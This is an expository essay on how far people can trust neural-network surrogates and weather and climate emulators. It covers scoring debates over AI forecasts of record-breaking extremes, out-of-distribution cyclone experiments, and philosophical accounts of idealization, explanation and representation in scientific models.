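Physical reasons are stronger evidence when we have them. We trust the computed speed of a shock in new flows because the conservation laws explain why the false viscosity doesn't affect it. Physical reasons also help us decide which past tests are relevant. Tests of the radioactivity model with other materials over simple terrain would be weak evidence that it works for a reactor among hills, because hills change the wind's direction. We can seldom explain similarly why a neural network's success should carry over to new cases, so we have to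 rely more on tests.

### Testing a surrogate

A test on randomly chosen runs is a poor guide to how a surrogate will perform on other kinds of input. Someone who plans to use a surrogate beyond its training data should therefore hold out runs that differ from the training runs at least as much as the intended inputs will. For a new range of speeds, this means training without the fastest flows and testing on them. For a warmer climate, it means holding out the warmest scenario, and for a new region, it means holding out a whole region.

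Tests of conserved quantities need no reference solution, and they can expose errors too small to notice in a single step. Suppose an emulator of the global atmosphere produces 3.0 millimetres of evaporation a day and 2.9 millimetres of rain. The air would have to gain about 36 millimetres of water in a year, but the real atmosphere holds only about 25. The mismatch is harmless in a three-day forecast but serious in a century-long simulation. As with energy and forces, passing such a test does not show that the rainfall is right.

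Users also need a warning when an input lies outside the training data. Checking each variable separately is not enough. Suppose that temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so that hot days are nearly always humid. A day that is two standard deviations hotter than average and two drier is within the usual range of both variables, but the combination is extremely unusual. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for correlation, expresses this as a number. For two variables x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r, its square is

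d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²).

For the hot, dry day, d is 8.9, but it is only 2.1 for an equally hot day that is as unusually humid as the first is dry. Another common check is to train several networks from different random starting points and distrust their predictions for inputs on which they disagree. This check can miss errors that the networks share.

*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for emulators, which are networks that imitate climate models. An emulator should be adequate for a scientific purpose, trustworthy within its intended scope, and accessible to researchers who did not build it. According to the paper's checklist, developers should begin with a scientific question and choose data and tests to suit it. For example, an emulator that produces only daily values may be of little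 use for estimating wind power, however well it scores on average. More detailed maps are an improvement only if the physically relevant features are more accurate. Developers should also state the conditions in which users should not trust the emulator.

To see how much scientists use such tools, Schmidt and colleagues examined the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, an emulator of the global atmosphere, by 15 June 2026. More than half only mentioned it. Two used it to learn something new, one about how tropical cyclones form and the other about very rare extremes of rainfall and temperature. These counts are weak evidence about ACE2's quality, because the paper introducing it had appeared only the year before. Schmidt and colleagues think that a lack of trust, practical obstacles and poor contact between developers and users, rather than poor output, usually keep scientists from using emulators.

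In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbe research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. The developers of an emulator may not know what others will do with its output, which makes its adequacy harder to judge. Schmidt and colleagues therefore expect users to run their own checks against observations before relying on it.

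Such checks cannot show whether an emulator will work in a much warmer climate. Melting sea ice, for instance, exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. A physical climate model represents this feedback explicitly, so a researcher can change it and see the effect. Emulators generally do not represent it explicitly, and Schmidt and colleagues think they cannot generalise well enough as the climate changes.

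## Why do different scores rank the same models differently?

Record-breaking weather is an early test of how learned models cope with conditions outside their training data. Several research groups ran such tests in 2026, often on the same models, and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagreed about how to score a forecast.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. For each calendar month and land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, which is nearly all the data the networks were trained on. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat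 records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even heat records made up only about one in 1,100 cases, so records hardly affect a model's average error for the year.

Over the whole year, most of the networks had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the networks cannot extrapolate properly and behave as if the most extreme value in their training data were a soft limit. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models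 remain indispensable".

### One signal, two forecasts

Suppose that 10 centimetres of rain fall on 20% of days and none on the others. A warning signal appears before 60% of the rainy days, but also before 10% of the dry ones. In 100 days, the signal appears 20 times, and rain follows 12 of those signals. It also rains on 8 of the 80 days without a signal.

One forecaster predicts 10 after a signal and 0 otherwise. This is wrong by 10 on 16 days in 100, so the mean squared error is 16. A second forecaster predicts the average outcome, which is 6 after a signal and 1 otherwise. The mean squared error is then

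(12 × 4² + 8 × 6² + 8 × 9² + 72 × 1²)/100 = 12.

If we count only the 20 rainy days, the order reverses, even though both forecasters used the same signal. The first forecaster's mean squared error is 8 × 10²/20 = 40, and the second's is (12 × 4² + 8 × 9²)/20 = 42. Someone who ignored the signal and predicted 10 every day would do better than either on the rainy days, with an error of 0, but would have an error of 80 overall.

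Scoring forecasts only on days with extreme weather leaves false alarms unpenalised, so a forecaster can score better by predicting extremes too often. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. GraphCast and similar networks resemble a forecaster who rarely predicts extremes, because their training rewards predictions close to the average of the likely outcomes. HRES is more like a forecaster who predicts extremes more often, because it follows a single possible course of the weather.

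The dilemma can also explain why the networks' errors grew with the margin. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 40 degrees. The best forecast by squared error is 38. It is too low by an average of 1.5 degrees on days that reach at least 39, and by 2 degrees on days that reach 40. Errors can therefore grow in this way even when nothing limits how high the forecast can go.

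Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, so they have no incentive to exaggerate. One such rule is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the chance of rain is 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, whereas one who reports 1 can expect 0.4. The rule stays proper only if the choice of which cases to score doesn't depend on what happened. If dry days were dropped, for example, reporting 1 would always give a perfect score of 0.

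Zhang and colleagues ran two checks that account for the dilemma. They compared how many records each model detected at a given rate of false alarms, and they compared errors in cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better on both, so the dilemma alone doesn't invalidate their result.

### Misses and false alarms

In June, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* with a test of how much information the forecasts contain. They replaced each forecast with the range of outcomes that followed similar forecasts, requiring that a higher forecast never give a lower range. In the rain example, this turns both the 10 and the 6 into "a 60% chance of rain", so the two forecasters tie. They then scored these probabilities with a form of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS).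 The CRPS adds up Brier scores for every threshold, but their version included only thresholds beyond the record. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, kind of record and forecast range they tested.

This shows what a user could get from a forecast after an ideal correction, ideal because it was fitted to the same year that was scored. When the correction was fitted to earlier years instead, for Pangu-Weather and HRES only, the ranking stayed mostly the same for fairly rare weather, but both models generally lost more of their potential at more extreme thresholds.

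In October, some of the same researchers joined Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the original study, to apply several scores to one set of forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, started all the models from the same ECMWF analyses and checked them against those analyses for 2022. Their counts for heat records show how differently the models behave:

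| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When they scored only observed records, HRES generally won, as before. When they used a *threshold-weighted* squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer ranges. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a record t, this score is

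(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature one degree above it, the score is 1. If the forecast is one degree above and the temperature one degree below, it is 3. A false alarm therefore costs three times as much as an equally large miss, and false alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's total.

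The rain example gives the same reversals. Suppose that the previous record was 8 centimetres. Lower scores are better:

| Score | Question it answers | 10 or 0 | 6 or 1 | Always 10 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all days | How large are the errors overall? | 16 | 12 | 80 | 20 |
| Squared error, rainy days only | How large were the errors when the event happened? | 40 | 42 | 0 | 100 |
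| Threshold-weighted squared error | How large are the errors above the record, including false alarms? | 3.2 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Brier score after recalibration | How much could a user learn from the forecast? | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The third row shows a weakness of the threshold-weighted score. The second forecaster never predicts more than 8 centimetres, so scores no better than someone who predicts 0 every day. After recalibration, the second forecaster's signal affects the score again.

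Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their values matched the outcomes. The models were about equally informative about records, except Pangu-Weather, which was somewhat worse. Most of the difference in scores came from mismatches between forecast values and outcomes. A user could correct much of this mismatch by learning, for example, that a model's forecasts of extreme heat are usually too mild.

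For people who act on the raw forecasts, the better model depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, so no score can settle the choice unless it reflects the forecast's purpose. For every 100 heat records, HRES missed 47 and raised about 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised about 11. HRES is therefore better for users if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better otherwise.

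### Forecasts that give probabilities

All the models discussed so far give a single value. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic networks to have similar trouble with records, because these networks learn from the same data. The team is now testing some, according to Physics World, and two other groups published such tests in October.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

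Forecasting centres usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast. A standard correction cut the share of records that the physics ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the networks. But the corrected ensemble overstated the probability of records by a factor of about 1.4, and the correction improved its Brier score by only 14%.

Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had much smaller errors on record days than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. That average comes entirely from physical equations, so a model can do worse than HRES on this test for reasons other than a lack of physics.

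Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using the CRPS for values beyond the record. When forecasts for two days ahead were checked against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better, and a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. They then raised the threshold above the record by two standard deviations of the yearly extremes. The advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62%, but there were only 28 such cases, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

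About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred and it gave a record less probability. When a record did occur, its ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but someone who mainly fears an unforeseen heatwave would want to know whether a model's improvement comes from fewer false alarms or from better forecasts of the heatwaves that occur.

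### Which data count as the truth?

WeatherNext 2 did clearly better than the physics ensemble on actual heat records in the study by Wessel and colleagues, and slightly worse in the one by Van Velthoven and colleagues. Both studies covered 2022, but they used different grids, record periods and reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly checked forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses, which WeatherNext 2 starts from and was partly trained on, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5.

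ERA5 and the operational analyses are close for ordinary weather but differ greatly on extremes. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Each model tends to score best against the data it was built around. When the models were scored against ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast lost most of their advantage over the physics ensemble and sometimes fell behind it. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the two networks were again 7% to 19% better than the ensemble on records three to three and a half days ahead. The stations are the best available check, although both datasets already include their measurements.

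In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5 as truth and HRES against the operational analyses. They also compared HRES with operational versions of two networks using only the analyses, and HRES still performed better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 with every combination. For heat and cold records found in ERA5, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was also the truth, while HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analyses were the truth. For observed wind records, HRES had the smallest errors in every combination.

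The original finding is best supported for the strength of record winds in single-value forecasts. For temperature, whether it holds depends on the reference data. For probabilistic forecasts of heat, most of the evidence now favours the networks.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

None of these scores shows whether a network can forecast an event stronger than any in its training data. Even forecasting a local record may not test this, because the networks learn from the whole globe and the same weather may be ordinary a thousand kilometres away. To test extrapolation directly, researchers have to control the training data.

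Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a version of FourCastNet without strong cyclones. A *gray swan* is a physically possible event that is absent from the records. They removed every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they trained a second version with a random quarter missing but the strong cyclones kept. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose central pressure falls below 970 hectopascals.

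The two versions of the model were equally good at forecasting global weather and weaker cyclones. The version trained on strong cyclones forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely took the pressure below 980 hPa. When it was started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A user who looked only at global scores would have missed this.

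They also trained versions without strong cyclones from a single ocean basin. These versions could still forecast many Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. But strong storms outside the tropics, which were in all the training sets, had not helped the first version. Training on other low-pressure storms was evidently not enough unless those storms worked in a similar way.

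The same distinction may explain the celebrated forecasts of heavy rain around Dubai in April 2024. The area received 60 millimetres in 12 hours, when the most it had received in the training data was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi stayed below 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found many similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. It argues that the networks transferred what they had learned from those storms, which it calls *translocation*, and reports no sign of extrapolation from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have taken too much computation.

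A network can therefore do well on local records and still fail on storms without precedent anywhere in the world. The cyclone experiment used only one fairly early network, so other networks might handle such storms, but the 2026 studies of records don't show that any would.

### Does the storm have the right structure?

A model can score better than another over the area around a storm and still predict the storm's peak winds less accurately. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones. Near the storms, GenCast's CRPS was 3% to 5% better than FourCastNet 3's, but for about the first six days GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted cyclone positions better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. However, FGN's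 peak winds were too weak, and the physics ensemble's were closer.

The most likely cause is the training data, since cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5 itself. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

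Other tests check whether the variables in a forecast are consistent with each other. Suppose the wind is 10 metres per second and each kilogram of air holds 10 grams of water vapour, so the product, which measures how fast the air carries moisture, is 100. One forecast gives 11 and 9, and another gives 11 and 11. Both are wrong by 1 in each variable, but the product is 99 in the first and 121 in the second, which is a large difference for someone forecasting heavy rain.

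Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, applied 25 such measures to six networks and GFS, an American physics-based model, for 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones. They scored each measure from 0 to 100 by how closely it agreed with ERA5. Models with small ordinary errors usually, but not always, scored well. For the cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% in each of 15 ordinary error measures, but their structure scores were 9.5 points apart. Across the cyclones, Aurora best reproduced the winds circling the centre, and GraphCast best reproduced the warmth of the core.

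GFS came last, with an overall score of 27, compared with 36 to 46 for the networks. GFS computes the weather from physical equations, but the benchmark measures agreement with ERA5 at a particular place and time, so a physically consistent storm scores badly if it develops too early. Unlike GFS, the networks also started from ERA5. When Wang and colleagues scored GFS against its own analyses, its score rose only to 30, but this did not remove the difference in starting states.

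A network can do worse on a direct test of a physical law than on other scores. Above the lowest layer of air in a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the circling wind. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 show this balance, but in Sun and colleagues' experiment, FourCastNet's forecasts did not show it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on every storm.

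## Does a successful false model tell us how the world works?

FourCastNet's cyclones lacked the right balance of forces. A forecaster may be able to tolerate this error, but explaining why cyclones behave as they do takes more than a good forecast.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, illustrate the difference with Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the square of its period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, measured in Earth–Sun distances. Jupiter's distance is 5.2, so its period is √(5.2³), or 11.9 years. This *prediction* is accurate, but Kepler's laws do not *explain* why orbits have this shape or these periods. Isaac Newton derived both from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *Understanding*, in the demanding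 sense, means grasping an explanation well enough to work out what would happen if things were different. By Newton's law, a planet at Jupiter's distance from a star twice as heavy as the Sun would take 8.4 years to complete an orbit. Kepler's laws alone could not give this figure, because they do not include the star's mass.

### How can a falsehood explain anything?

Kepler's laws are very nearly true, so falsehood is not the reason they fail to explain planetary motion. Newton's explanation, however, falsely treats the Sun and planets as points. Philosophers therefore need an account of how an explanation can succeed despite false assumptions. In this debate they use "idealization" for any deliberate distortion, a looser sense than Norton's.

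Michael Strevens holds that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the phenomenon we want to explain. A cause makes a difference if the phenomenon no longer follows once we remove that cause from a correct causal model. Rice (2018) opposes this view in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* but gives a standard example of it. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. Theorists often explain the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but a thin gas behaves as if they didn't, so a theorist who makes this assumption is in effect telling readers that collisions are irrelevant.

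This account suits many solvers, provided we specify what we want to explain. The upwind calculation of drifting smoke can explain the puff's position after a day, since a wind of 10 metres per second does carry smoke 864 kilometres in that time. It cannot explain the puff's width, which comes almost entirely from the grid. The account also covers artificial viscosity, even though the simulation fails without it. The false term misdescribes the strength of the friction, which does not affect the speed of a shock. Strevens can therefore accept that the simulation explains the shock's speed while denying that it explains the shock's width.

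Elgin (2022) goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that we often ought to leave details out because they would hide the pattern we are looking for. A paint sample has a size, a weight and a smell, but people use it to show a colour. Elgin says it *exemplifies* the colour, and that good models exemplify features of their targets in the same way. One of Elgin's examples is a dripping tap, where the neck of water above a drop is much longer than it is wide just before the drop breaks off, so a theorist can treat the neck as a line and ignore gravity. The simplified equations show why different liquids, dripping in different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point. A complete solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for one tap would include that shape, but Elgin thinks it would not let us see that gravity is irrelevant or that the shape recurs.

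A discretised solver does badly by this standard. It is an attempt at the complete solution, and its output is millions of numbers with no indication of which ones matter. Dividing the water into cells does not draw attention to the shape of the neck. However, Elgin underrates what people can do with such a program. A user who runs it with and without gravity, and for both water and oil, can discover that the shape stays the same. The understanding then comes from comparing the runs, which only a user who already suspects that gravity might not matter would think to do.

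Rice objects that many distortions cannot be confined to irrelevant details because they run through the whole model. One that Rice lists is "modeling a continuous system discretely". Rice's main example from physics is the *lattice gas*, in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid, so they can move in only six directions. When particles meet at a node with a total momentum of zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, but with enough particles the model reproduces many large-scale behaviours of real fluids. According to Rice, the model can explain these behaviours because of *universality*, which means that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. If the lattice gas and a real fluid belong to the same class of systems, the details in which they differ do not affect the behaviour they share. Physicists can then use the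 model to find out how the flow depends on properties such as viscosity.

Rice is right that discretisation affects every number in a solver, but we can sometimes still isolate its effect. For example, the modified equation of the upwind scheme expresses the grid's main effect as one diffusion term of known strength. Rice's description fits implicit large-eddy simulation better, because there the truncation error also stands in for the effect of the small eddies, and nobody could remove the error and keep the turbulence.

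Universality also depends on the systems having something in common. Collisions in the lattice gas conserve the number of particles and their momentum, as collisions between ordinary molecules do. The hexagonal grid matters too, because on a square grid the flow would depend on its direction. A defender of Strevens can say that these shared features make the difference and that the model represents them accurately. Rice denies that the explanation depends on representing such features accurately, but for fluids the defender has the better case, because we can name the features.

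### Taking the false assumption out

One way to find out whether a false assumption matters is to remove it and see whether the result still holds. Philosophers call this *de-idealization* and usually trace the idea to a 1985 article by Ernan McMullin. Critics object that scientists can seldom do this because they lack a complete description of the target system. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that scientists can do without one by showing that the false model comes close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic description, which may be false in other ways.

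The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

allows for their attraction through the constant a and for their size through b. (P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a universal constant.) For carbon dioxide at 27°C and atmospheric pressure, the two equations differ by only 0.4%. If we squeeze the gas into a fiftieth of the volume, the ideal law gives a pressure 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. The second equation still treats molecules as hard spheres, but the comparison shows roughly where the first is safe to use.

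Refining a grid is a check of the same kind. The step size corresponds to a and b, and the continuous equation is the more realistic model, even though air is not continuous. Luo and Chua accept that this method sometimes fails, either because the assumptions are too entangled to vary separately or because the result jumps when a parameter reaches its limit. Scientists can then look for the result in a different kind of model. Early models of black holes assumed a high degree of symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without it. Similarly, someone whose solver does not converge for a flow with shocks could try a solver built on other principles.

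Scientists can also compare an idealized model directly with measurements. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom won early acceptance largely because it gave nearly the measured value of the Rydberg constant, which is used to calculate the wavelengths of the atom's light, though physicists later abandoned the model. A check like this can justify relying on a result without explaining why it is right. Users of neural networks often have only this kind of check, such as comparing a surrogate with its solver or a forecast with the weather.

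### Do neural networks represent anything?

Programmers decide which variables in a solver stand for pressure and which for velocity, but nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that networks can still represent their targets, much as very simple models do. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are the same kind, and the board ends up segregated. Although no city works like this, the model supports the true conclusion that even weak preferences make a city prone to segregation. On the view of representation Sullivan favours, a model needs a key for turning facts about the model into true claims about its target, but it doesn't have to resemble the target. For example, a colour negative supports the same conclusions about a face as an ordinary photograph,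 once we know that the colours are reversed.

*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) recounts an earlier paper in which Sullivan argued that *opacity*, the difficulty of knowing how a network gets from its input to its output, does not by itself prevent understanding. Schelling's model explains the same things whether it runs on a board or on a computer, so a user need not know the code. For Sullivan, the real obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected that we know the rule in Schelling's model because Schelling put it there. This objection is strong because evidence can firmly link a surrogate's output to a real flow even if we don't know the rule that produced the output. Sullivan accepts that most networks in science show only how something could happen,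 unless there is outside evidence that it does happen that way.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that ordinary practice lacks the key Sullivan needs. Users of a traditional model reason about its parts, such as what a friction term does, whereas users of a generic network, designed with few assumptions about the subject, just run it and read the output. The output represents something, such as tomorrow's air pressure, but Kieval thinks the network itself is not a scientific representation unless we define the term so broadly that it becomes almost trivial.

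On Kieval's account, networks may qualify if their designers build in knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, is designed around facts about distance. For example, if one building block of a protein is 3 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third cannot be more than 7 units apart. Such a constraint gives the designers some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot interpret it. By the same reasoning, there is more reason to think that a network represents the forces between atoms if it derives them from an energy than if it predicts them directly, though the energy may still be wrong.

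*Are the AI models used in science really models?* (2026) argues that most of them are measuring instruments instead. Its main example is a trial in which economists paid Indian farmers not to burn crop waste. To find out who had burned their fields, they trained a program to detect burn scars in satellite images. The program was not a neural network, though one could have done the job. Its output was a measurement, like a thermometer reading. The trial, not the program, showed that burning fell when farmers received part of the money in advance. On this view, a network gives scientists *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to predict or control something, but they have to look elsewhere for explanations.

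The comparison with a thermometer suits a model that identifies burn scars better than it suits a surrogate. A thermometer responds to the object it touches, and a satellite image carries a trace of the fire, but a surrogate that predicts the airflow around a new wing receives no physical signal from that wing. It is more like a table of logarithms, a quick substitute for a calculation. As with other models, its user can also experiment with it by changing the inputs.

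### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets well has also learned Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next bins from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. In solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

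They next trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Force depends in a simple way on masses and distance, so a network that had already worked those out should need few examples. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to see what law the predictions followed. The true law is

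F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

A network can predict almost perfectly without having learned the governing law in a form it can use elsewhere. The training simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so each planet kept repeating the same ellipse, and continuing an ellipse requires no knowledge of forces. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they had a network trained on legal moves reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal.

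The strangeness of the five formulas deserves less weight. A program that searches for formulas will find one for almost any set of poor predictions, and a different one for the next set. The test was also harder for the network than for the comparison model. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so its positions can be used to calculate its acceleration but provide little information about its mass, which is also needed to calculate the force. However, the difficulty of inferring mass cannot explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

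*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the bins. Training began with a random code for each bin, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Inside the network, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could not work out a force that depends on distance.

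Liu and colleagues trained other transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They varied how many recent positions a network could use, and then checked how well a weighted sum of its internal activity matched the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. A score of 1 is a perfect match:

| Positions available | Force | Ellipse |
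|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks of the same type therefore encoded Newton's quantity or Kepler's, depending on how much of the past they could use. Those with the longer history predicted better, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one that encoded Kepler's quantity.

Two positions are enough because of the discretised form of Newton's law of motion,

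r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h²a,

where r is now the planet's position, h is the time step and a is the acceleration. A network that receives only the last two positions has to supply the final term somehow. But the formula also makes the acceleration a weighted sum of three positions. It might therefore be possible to read the force from any accurate two-position network, whether or not the network computes a force as a separate step.

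Liu and colleagues looked for quantities inside the networks, which is a different test from asking a network to apply them to a new task. Every sun in their data also had the same mass, so no network could have learned how the force depends on the sun's mass. Their results still show that the data format and network design contributed much to the failure in the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues themselves mention that researchers recovered the law of gravity from an earlier network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. The original experiment is good evidence that accurate predictions don't establish that a network has learned a law, but weak evidence that networks in general cannot learn one.

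### Understanding from outside the network

For a surrogate, the explanation may already exist in the solver. Buijsman and Durán discuss Helen Meskhidze's work on cosmology, where researchers use fast neural networks in place of slow simulations of how matter gathers into galaxies. The researchers can then try many values for the constants that describe the universe and find those that lead to the distribution of matter we observe. To explain why those values lead to that distribution, they have to turn to the simulation, which is based on the law of gravity.

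A comparison of two models of past global warming has a similar outcome. One model is a single equation that balances the energy reaching and leaving the Earth, and the other is trained on data. Both reproduce the warming only if their inputs include human influences. The trained model therefore supports the claim that people caused the warming, but the energy equation also helps explain how: greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes.

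A solver can explain a network's answers only where the two agree. Suzanne Kawamleh studied a network that replaced part of a climate model's treatment of clouds. The network failed when seas were more than 4 degrees warmer than those in its training data. Understanding is tested by asking what would happen in different conditions, and here the physical model could no longer explain the network's answers because it would have given different ones.

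Weather networks often forecast better than the physics model behind their training data, so that model cannot fully explain their success, and researchers have to study the networks themselves. Kieval warns that methods for reading a network's internal activity mainly explain the network rather than the physical system it models. Liu and colleagues could look for forces and ellipses only because they already knew about both. In a less familiar subject, a search for formulas might suggest a new law, but scientists would have to test it against observations before it could explain anything.

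Researchers can also learn by experimenting on networks without interpreting their weights. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a likely reason for the missing butterfly effect this way. But they needed the true equations of Lorenz 96 for comparison, and nobody has an equally complete set for the atmosphere.

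## Is relying on a false model the same as believing something false?

Philosophers usually answer that relying on something and believing it are different attitudes. Someone who runs a solver may spend weeks drawing conclusions from a description of the world that they would reject if asked about it. The distinction is meant to explain how this can be rational for people who want true beliefs.

### Accepting without believing

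The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything we can observe. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he explains that to *accept* a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working with it. Scientists who accept a theory use it to design experiments and expect new theories to be compatible with it. They can do this without deciding whether the unobservable things it describes exist.

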